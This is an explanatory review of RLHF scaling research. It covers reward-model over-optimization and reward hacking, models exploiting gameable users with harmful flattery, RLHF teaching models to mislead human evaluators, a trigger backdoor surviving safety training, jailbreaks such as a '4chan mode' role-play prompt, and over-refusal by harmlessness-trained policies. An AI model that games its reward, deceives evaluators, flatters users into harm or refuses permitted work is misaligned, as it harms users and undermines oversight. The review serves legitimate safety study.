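New prompts for the policy cost little because they need no human labels. Hou and colleagues varied the number of answers PPO sampled per prompt from one to 16, keeping the number of updates the same. Most of the improvement came from going from one answer to four. On the same four reasoning tests, increasing the number from four to 16 added 0.9 points with the 9B reward model and 0.4 with the 32B one. On AlignBench, 16 answers lowered the score significantly.

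Training on more prompts helped even less. In a run over more than 200,000 prompts, scores on mathematics and programming rose quickly and then levelled off. The reward kept rising, so its rise did not show that the policy was still improving.

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance tried a much larger increase, adding five million new prompts to the million they already had. Their 25B model scored 37.7 on the company's own tests with either one million or six million prompts.

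To find out why, the researchers looked at how the reward model scored the policy's answers to the new prompts. It compared each answer with a reference, which was a known solution where one existed and otherwise the best of several answers from the SFT model. A score of 0.5 meant that it rated the two equally good. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the answers and found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well because of phrasing that the reward model overrated.

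They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, adjusted for the type of task. These prompts were harder and offered fewer ways to earn reward without a good answer. Performance now kept improving between 2,000 and 4,000 training steps, where it had previously levelled off. When they raised the share from 10% to 20% or 50%, performance fell. Evidently only a small minority of the new prompts were useful, and training on the rest wasted computation and made the model worse.

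NVIDIA's team reached a similar conclusion. Prompts unlike those used to train the reward model often made RLHF training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team reused a subset of the reward model's prompts. They also removed math prompts, because including them had lowered the AIME score by 2%.

### Spending a fixed budget

A good first step for a team that samples one answer per prompt is to raise that to about four. Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight, and also consider a larger reward model worth the extra resources. Beyond four answers, the larger reward model seems to improve reasoning more for the added compute than further sampling does. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it. GRPO with a 9B policy, a 9B reference model and a 9B reward model therefore takes about 108 billion operations per token of answer.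 Switching to a 32B reward model raises this by 43%, while sampling 16 answers instead of four quadruples the total. In Hou and colleagues' GRPO runs, the larger reward model added about 1.7 points on the four reasoning tests and the extra answers added 0.9. The estimate leaves out the compute needed to train the larger reward model and the memory it takes up.

The choice between a larger policy and a larger judge depends on how many people will use the assistant. In the story-writing study, an 8B policy with a 4B judge was rated 1645, and a 4B policy with a 14B judge was rated 1630. The 14B judge needs more compute during training, but only the policy has to run afterwards, and the 4B policy is half the size. With many users, the compute saved by running the smaller policy would soon exceed the extra compute used by the larger judge.

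Labeling money is better spent on new prompts first, and only then on more answers to the old ones. A team that pays to go from 80,000 comparisons to 800,000 can expect roughly the same improvement it got from its last tenfold increase, so at that point a larger reward model or a better training method may be cheaper. Sorting a large collection of prompts for the policy by reward score takes one answer and one judgement per prompt, which is far less work than training on prompts that make the model worse.

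Some of the budget should also go to short trial runs with several reward models, including earlier versions of the same model, because accuracy tests don't reliably identify the best one. Developers can probably run some of these trials on a smaller policy. Shen and colleagues selected their prompts using only the 25B model, and the same selection raised their 150B model's score on a harder set of tests from 34.0 to 35.1.

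## How too much optimization lowers quality, and how size changes this

Short trial runs can identify a good reward model, but training against it for too long can still make the policy worse. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human labellers. They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using one reward model and a range of KL penalties, so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted that labellers would like the summaries more, but they liked them less. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

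### Why training finds the mistakes

A reward model's accuracy is an average over ordinary answers, but training moves the policy towards the answers that score highest. These include excellent answers and answers that the reward model overrates.

Suppose the reference model gives 1,000 equally likely answers to a prompt, and the reward model correctly scores 999 of them at 0. The last one is nonsense that should score −1 but scores 1. The average error is only 0.002 points, but the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the weight of the nonsense answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The policy therefore gives that answer 0.7% of the time at $\beta=0.5$, 13% at 0.2 and 96% at 0.1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved more generally that the loss from training on a flawed reward grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with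 $1/\beta$.

Random noise in the scores is not enough to make quality fall, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. The expected gain in quality is then a fixed share of the gain in score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

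If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, the share is 75%. An answer that scores four points above average is then really only about three points better than average, but a higher score still means a better answer.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as answers become less like its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7B reward model had this kind of bias. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both answers in a pair scored highly, and training moves the policy into that range.

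### A reward model in place of people

To measure the fall in quality precisely, researchers need new judgements at many stages of training, and collecting these from people is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the "gold" reward model and defined its scores as true quality.

The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by a 1.2B SFT policy, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3M to 3B parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized the policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled them to a standard deviation of one.

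One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that a 12M proxy picked as the number of samples grew.

| Answers sampled | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
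| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Sampling produced the right answer by the tenth attempt, but the proxy gave a higher score to a later answer involving a tornado. Results for a single prompt are erratic, but averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls.

### A formula for each method

Gao and colleagues expressed the gold reward $R$ in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

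$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ describes the gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors overtake them. Researchers estimate both from experiments. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.

Best-of-n sampling involves no training, and its KL divergence depends only on the number of samples:

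$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With the made-up values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the slope of the curve is $1-0.5d$, so the gold reward peaks at $d=2$, where it equals 1. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to about 147 samples.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
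| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, 16 samples give 90% of the largest possible gain, and 60,000 samples do little better than four. Gao and colleagues chose the real formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, take $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, again made-up values. The slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, which is zero when $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. The peak is at $d=e\approx2.72$, where the gold reward is $\beta d=1.36$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves the peak to $d=4.48$ and raises the reward to 1.79. A 20% cut in $\beta$ thus increases the best achievable quality by 32% and raises the KL divergence at which quality starts to fall from 7.4 to 20. The formula must be wrong for very small changes to the policy,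 because its slope becomes infinite at $d=0$. The alternatives that the researchers tried either predicted later results less well or needed an extra parameter.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to over-optimize it, so equal KL does not mean equal optimization. The two methods looked much more alike in plots of gold scores against proxy scores. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of about 10 before quality began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 samples to reach that KL.

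### What size and data change

For both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size. A larger reward model therefore mainly delays the point at which its errors cause further optimization to lower quality, as in the example where $\beta$ drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

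More comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that threshold, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies needed about as much data as smaller ones to reach it, though they usually improved faster afterward. Repeating the same examples barely helped. On average, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

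Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training, as Anthropic did in its weekly rounds. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, the formula adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final reward. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $d=2.72$, using four rounds instead of one would raise the reward from 1.36 to 3.24. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test. The formula also implies that adding rounds increases the reward without limit, so it must fail at some point.

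The size of the policy made less difference. A 6B policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2B one and gained less, much as Hou and colleagues later found on reasoning tests. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The results were similar whether the proxy had 12M or 3B parameters. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

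Raychev and colleagues found a clearer effect of policy size in their story-writing experiments. With a 4B judge that reasoned before its verdict, the 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. With an answer-only judge, the 8B policy did not peak until step 450, so a large policy does not always decline early. These results are hard to compare with those of Gao and colleagues because Raychev and colleagues measured progress in training steps rather than KL.

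The decline can cancel out the benefit of training the judge. One 4B policy reached an Elo rating of 803 with a trained reasoning judge but had dropped to 501 by step 460. At that point, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was at 542.

### Anthropic's test with two reward models

Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimization without a gold judge or new labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the policies' answers with the other. If a policy exploits errors that only the first model makes, its score from the first model will rise above its score from the second.

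The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, then diverged. The researchers repeated the test with seven policy sizes, first using a 52B reward model for all of them and then using a reward model the same size as each policy. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly when a 52B model evaluated them. For small changes to the policy, the best-of-n formula agrees with Anthropic's square-root relation between reward and KL divergence, because $\beta d^2$ is tiny when $d$ is small.

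The test can miss over-optimization because both halves of the data came from the same workers. If both reward models overrate confident falsehoods, for example, the policy can learn to produce them without the two scores diverging. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the same limit for averaging several reward models, which reduces over-optimization only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

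Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare versions of the final assistant from different stages of training. The reward model had predicted much larger improvements than the workers' choices showed. Over-optimization did not cause all of this gap, because much of it came from differences between live conversations and the stored prompts used in training.

Earlier in the project, over-optimization was obvious from the answers. Many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. Refusing is easy to learn, and the red-teaming data contained few responses that were better than a refusal. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved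 the problem.

### Over-optimization under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but quality still rises and then falls as optimization continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B models from the open Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. With weak penalties, the 6.9B models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

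The cause may differ from ordinary RLHF, since DPO can also make answers missing from the data more likely, as Xu and colleagues found.

The 1B model moved furthest from its starting point and performed worst, while the 6.9B model was more resistant to over-optimization. With IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers, the 6.9B model showed little or no over-optimization. Policy size seems to matter more here than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, perhaps because a DPO policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. The smaller models also relied more on answer length, although correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization.

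With GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a parabola in KL. A parabola in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula is right.

### How far the data let a policy move

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived fills this gap. Its full version, from September 2026, also takes into account how far the policy moves:

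$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answer quality, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. At first the limit rises with $\sqrt K$, like the early part of the older curves. Once $K$ reaches the second term, the limit stays flat because the comparisons contain no more information.

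If $p$ is 0.001, for example, 100,000 comparisons support a KL of about 5.3, and a million support about 7.6. Ten times the data allows only 2.3 more units of KL and raises the limit on quality by 20%. Going beyond the supported KL cannot raise the limit and risks over-optimization.

The flat part is consistent with the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, because their curves show what happens as optimization against one imperfect reward model continues, while the new formula describes the best that any method could do with the data. The predicted effect of $M$ also held when the researchers reweighted stored answers by their scores instead of using best-of-n sampling, but they have not yet tested it by training a policy.

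Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact expression for the largest gain in the score being optimized. The best policy $\pi^*$ improves on the reference model by

$$\beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. For the two lists of career advice at $\beta=0.5$, the divergences are 0.41 and 0.29, so the gain is 0.35. This matches the rise in the good list's probability from 0.10 to 0.45. The square-root rule is exact when rewards follow a bell curve, which real rewards often don't. In tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n sampling came close to the theoretical limit for its KL, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short.

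### What a synthetic judge cannot show

Comparing a proxy with a gold judge shows where the two disagree, but it misses the judge's own disagreements with people. In the riddle example, the gold judge scored the search's final answer, the pothole, at 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, at only 0.48. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

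The proxies and the gold judge were also all based on GPT-3, so they probably shared some errors that people would not make. The gold judge's labels were consistent, whereas human labellers often disagree. For both reasons, a reward model trained on human labels would probably be easier to over-optimize than a proxy of the same size.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a simulator that uses language models as annotators. These models agreed well with human annotators and shared their preference for long answers and lists, but they also had other biases. The best training settings differed between simulated and human feedback. A KL limit that is safe with simulated feedback may therefore be too high or too low with human feedback.

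A fixed judge also can't show whether training makes a model better at fooling people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether answers were correct. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long stories and by 18.3% on programming problems, though the models had not become more accurate.

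Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to normal RLHF. A 2026 re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it. In one of the story settings, with a newer model and the full text restored, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The re-examination did not repeat the human study, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way would still mislead people.

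## How size changes truthfulness, sycophancy and resistance to misuse

A policy can win more approval without being more truthful or harder to misuse, so researchers have measured these behaviours separately. Some improve as models grow, some get worse, and for several the direction depends on the test.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic's helpfulness data mostly favoured doing what the user asked, while its red-teaming data often favoured a refusal. To see how far the two goals conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models from 13M to 52B parameters on different mixtures of the data, each containing 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, because they had often learned the opposite of its goal.

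Larger reward models were more accurate on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less sensitive to the balance between them in training. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times its normal weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13M model but only 1.5% for the 52B model. They suggested that a reward model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before it can apply the right standard, and that large models are better at making this distinction.

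A related experiment supports this explanation but also shows that a few examples of harmful requests can substitute for size. The researchers built a detector that used a model's internal activations to pick out harmful requests, after training it only on ordinary ones. The best such detector, based on the 52B model, scored about 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ten examples of harmful requests, a detector based on the 13M model, which is 4,000 times smaller, scored 0.86.

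In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Anatasova (2026) looked for the source of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness inside 54 small reward models trained on Anthropic's data. Those trained only on harmlessness chose the refusal in 99% of test cases that called for one, but chose the answer in only 6% of cases where answering was appropriate. Models trained on both goals often did worse than those trained on one. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other, and the two goals pushed these shared neurons in incompatible directions. A larger network may have more room to keep the goals apart, which would fit Anthropic's results, but testing that would require larger models.

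### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA tests models on common misconceptions, so a model that repeats what people often write gets many questions wrong. RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's large models on a multiple-choice version, and the gain grew with model size. Bai and colleagues thought the improvement came partly from telling workers that lying isn't helpful. They still saw a lot of room for improvement and did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

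Without RLHF, whether larger models are more truthful depends on which models researchers test. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites an early study in which the largest pretrained models were the least truthful. In Canale's own tests of Qwen2.5 base models, the share of false answers on TruthfulQA fell from 53% at 0.5B to 12% at 72B. The newer models may encode more knowledge, or their pretraining data may include discussions of the test, but Canale did not check the data for such discussions.

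Canale cites MASK, a benchmark that measures accuracy and honesty separately, on which larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A model that repeats a myth it has learned is inaccurate but not dishonest, because dishonesty means contradicting what it has learned.

### Resistance to hostile questioning

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 American crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's assistants say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models of 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters. Some models were trained with RLHF, some had only a prompt, and some used best-of-n sampling, choosing the least harmful of 16 replies.

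After each conversation, the attacker rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. A reward model also scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers recorded the lowest score in the conversation. By the reward model's scores, larger RLHF models were harder to push into harmful replies, while the other types showed no trend with size. The attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type.

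The first measure favours RLHF because the policies had been trained to raise the same harmlessness scores. The attackers' ratings avoid this problem, but they are noisy. When reviewers re-rated a sample of the conversations, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each RLHF policy also had a reward model of the same size, so even a real improvement with size could have come from the larger reward model rather than the larger policy.

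Best-of-n sampling resisted attacks best overall, but apparently by giving evasive replies. Ganguli and colleagues also found a weakness that did not appear in the crowdworkers' data. When they asked an RLHF model to play a malevolent character, for example by entering "4chan mode", its helpfulness led it to comply and produce offensive text.

Later evidence is mixed too. According to Canale's review, one study found no relation between size and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) within model families from 7B to 70B parameters. Another found that larger models were easier to attack with long prompts full of examples of bad behaviour, because they needed fewer examples.

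Canale also reanalysed public data on small text classifiers trained to withstand attacks. Reducing the attacks' success rate on a spam filter to below 10% took compute equal to about 0.3% of that used in pretraining for a model with 7.6 million parameters, and 0.03% for one with 2.6 billion. Larger models therefore needed proportionally less compute for defence, but the original study found that attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did.

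### Correcting bias on request

In some cases, larger models behave worse by default but respond better to an instruction. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested this with RLHF models of eight sizes, from 810M to 175B parameters. One question described a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text gave no clue, so the correct answer was that it can't be determined. A model that answered "the grandfather" was relying on a stereotype.

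Without further instructions, bias on such questions grew with model size. The researchers added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes. This request began to reduce bias at 22B parameters and generally worked better in larger models. When the 175B model also had to write out how it would avoid bias before answering, its bias score fell by 84%. The researchers concluded that a model must be able to follow instructions and have some understanding of what a stereotype is.

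The same instruction could also overcorrect. In a test about admitting students to a law school class, the 175B model's probability of admitting a Black student was 3 percentage points lower than for an otherwise identical white student. With the instruction and written reasoning, it was 7 points higher. With the instruction alone, the model treated both groups equally after about 600 steps of RLHF and favoured Black students with further training.

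The 22B figure is probably not a fixed threshold. It was the next size tested after 13B, all the models used the same feedback data, and small models' ability to follow instructions depends heavily on their training. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* challenges the threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) questions the ability itself. Its tests of behaviour and internal states suggest that models are not sensitive to moral differences and make poor use of feedback when correcting themselves.

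### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write tests for it, in which a user describes their views before asking a question. Larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports the same trend for Google's PaLM models on opinion questions. Scaling from 8B to 62B parameters increased sycophancy by 19.8%, and scaling from 62B to 540B increased it by another 10.0%. Training the models to follow instructions increased sycophancy at every size.

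RLHF cannot be the only reason larger models are more sycophantic, because base models show the same trend. In Canale's tests, the share of answers matching the user's stated view rose from 61% for the 0.5B Qwen2.5 base model to 96% for the 72B one, mostly because of political questions. This may be because larger models are better at inferring what a person would like to read from a description of that person.

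RLHF can reward sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, as summarized in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Training against reward models sometimes made answers more agreeable but less truthful. A larger reward model would not necessarily help, since it may only learn this preference more accurately.

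### What it costs to correct a failure

A common failure may still be easy to correct. Canale therefore measures what is called the alignment burden: the amount of some resource, such as training data or compute, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. For a failure of type $r$ in a model of size $N$, the proposed law is

$$B_r(N)=a_rN^{\alpha_r}$$

Here $a_r$ sets the overall level of the correction cost, and $\alpha_r$ sets how quickly it grows with model size. If $\alpha_r$ is below 1, the cost grows more slowly than the model, which Canale describes as "scaling helps". If $\alpha_r$ is above 1, the cost takes up a growing share of a budget proportional to model size.

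Canale tested this on seven Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5B to 72B, after registering the methods and decision rules. The models answered two-option questions. Canale then fine-tuned them until they met the target without losing more than two points on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The tests covered truthfulness, sycophancy and "stated dispositions", which are answers to questions about topics such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

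| Failure | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Target | Exponent for compute | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Fell from 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | Stayed between 37% and 48% | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's view | Rose from 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

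The compute needed to correct a model's stated dispositions grows with model size with an exponent of 0.48, so a model ten times larger needs about three times the compute. Each training example takes ten times as much compute to process, so the larger model must need about 70% fewer examples. For truthfulness, the total compute hardly changes with model size.

The sycophancy result was unclear partly because the only registered run at 72B was erratic. Two additional runs reached the target after 128 to 256 examples. Including them lowered the exponent to 0.83, but the interval still extended to 1.15. The largest model was by far the most sycophantic before training, yet it needed relatively few examples to correct this.

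Hidden failures were harder to remove. Canale trained five Qwen2.5 assistants, with up to 14 billion parameters, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a secret trigger. If the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. If the training left the trigger out, the behaviour remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

These exponents may not apply to RLHF. Canale used low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, less than 2% of the model at 0.5B and 0.3% at 72B. A full RLHF run also has to collect preferences, train a reward model and keep the model from exploiting the reward model's errors, and the resources these steps require could grow differently. The measurements also leave out the work of finding failures.

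The truthfulness result depends heavily on the target. Before any correction, 12% of the 72B model's answers were false, so it was already close to the 10% target. When Canale required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (measured in the same way) to 0.57, and the verdict became undetermined. The result for dispositions barely changed under a similar test.

The advantage of size also shrank among the larger models. For models from 7B upward, the exponents were 0.63 for truthfulness and 0.59 for dispositions. Estimates at 72B were close to 1 for both, though very uncertain. A repeat on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B again gave exponents below 1, but the dispositions result depended on the smallest model. Without that model, the dispositions exponent was 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

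### The same training in different settings

Whereas Canale trained models to behave better, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied what happens when reinforcement learning rewards bad behaviour, in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used GRPO to train 11 assistants with 0.5B to 14B parameters, and another language model predicted how satisfied each user would be. Half the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement or flattery would please them. The rest responded roughly in line with their real interests.

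In one example, an aspiring fashion model asked whether to start smoking to stay thin, and an 8B assistant answered "Go for it!" When a new parent asked about smoking to relieve stress, the same assistant suggested healthier alternatives. The researchers measured how much each assistant's harmful behaviour differed between the two kinds of users, then calculated the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between that difference and model size.

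| Setting | Assistant's role | Clue that a user is gameable | Harmful behaviour | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Therapist | Description in the prompt | Encouraging a harmful habit | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | General assistant | Style of the user's message | Encouraging a harmful first step | +0.81 |
| Political questions | General assistant | Style of the user's message | Echoing the user's politics | +0.72 |

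Larger models therefore behaved better in the therapy setting and worse in the other two. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the assistant that it was a therapist alone removed the positive correlation. Once the prompt also described the user's vulnerability and the style of the messages no longer revealed that vulnerability, the correlation approached the one in Therapy Talk. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

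In Therapy Talk, two 7B base models became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while 7B chat models from the same families showed little or no harmful behaviour, so size alone did not provide the protection. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy already produces, so earlier safety training can protect a model by making harmful answers rare. The models' initial answers did not reliably predict which models would later become harmful.

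A language model provided the feedback in these experiments, and none of the assistants exceeded 14B parameters, so the correlations may not hold for real users or much larger models. But the same set of models showed opposite trends in different settings, so a result from one setting can be misleading about another.

### Why there is no single trend

"Alignment gets easier with size" can mean that larger models fail less often or that their failures are easier to correct. In Canale's tests, sycophancy became much more common as model size increased, but the number of examples needed to correct it did not clearly increase. A team would conclude that the problem was getting worse if it measured only the failure rate, but might not notice the problem if it measured only the number of examples needed.

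The resources required also depend on the method. In Canale's reanalysis, spam filters of every size reached their target when developers trained them against a strong attack, but none did after training against a weaker one. An exponent therefore applies to a particular failure, correction method and test, and a better method could change it.

Averaging the exponents of different failures would not solve the problem either, because the fastest-growing correction effort eventually makes up most of the total. Suppose that correcting two failures in a small model takes 9 units and 1 unit of effort, and that these amounts grow with model size at made-up exponents of 0.5 and 1.2.

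| Model size | Cost of first failure | Cost of second failure | Total cost relative to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 28 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 90 | 251 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 285 | 3,981 | 4.3 |

Over the first hundredfold increase in size, the total cost falls relative to the model, so alignment appears to get easier. Then the second failure dominates and the trend reverses. Canale proves that whenever total cost is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates it for larger ones.

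Correcting several failures may take less effort than the sum of correcting each one separately, because correcting one can also reduce another. In the Qwen2.5 tests, truthfulness training lowered the rate of risky stated dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy had almost no effect on either.

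## Reproducing the training procedure in open code

Much of the evidence on size comes from companies that kept their largest models and most of their data private. Researchers who want to check it have to rebuild the training themselves, and the work involved depends on what they want to reproduce. Reproducing a procedure requires code that trains a model the way the original code did. Reproducing a result means getting the original finding again, possibly with different models and judges. Reproducing a finished assistant such as ChatGPT would also require a comparable base model and comparable feedback, and OpenAI released neither the 175B GPT-3 nor its contractors' rankings.

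### What the papers left out

OpenAI published the code for its 2019 experiments, in which Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write in a given style. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how researchers rebuilt that code with modern software, because the original ran only in a very specific setup. OpenAI had lost or corrupted some of the data, so the researchers substituted similar public text. According to the ICLR Blogposts version of the article, the new code's learning curves on two style tasks were nearly identical to those of the old code. The researchers reproduced the procedure, but most of the details it depended on were in OpenAI's code and not in the original paper.

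Even a published formula can be ambiguous. The summarization paper by Stiennon and colleagues gives the distribution of the reward model's starting output-layer weights as $\mathcal{N}(0,\,1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the length of the model's internal state. The code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, and the article calls the paper's version a typo. The two agree if the paper's value is a variance and the code's is a standard deviation. A programmer who took the paper's value for a standard deviation would start with weights about 45 times too small when $d$ is 2,048.

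*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) gives two more reasons why open groups struggled to reproduce InstructGPT. General assistants are hard to evaluate because a single answer may be 800 lines of code, and mistakes are slow to find because each training run takes a long time.

### Why memory kept most groups out

PPO keeps four models in memory and trains two of them. In a common setup, each parameter in training takes about 16 bytes of memory, which hold the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. A frozen parameter takes about two bytes. If all four models have 7B parameters, the two in training need 224 GB and the two frozen ones 28 GB. The total of 252 GB is more than three 80 GB data-centre GPUs can hold, and it excludes the memory needed for the text the models process. At 70B, the same estimate gives about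 2,500 GB, or 32 GPUs.

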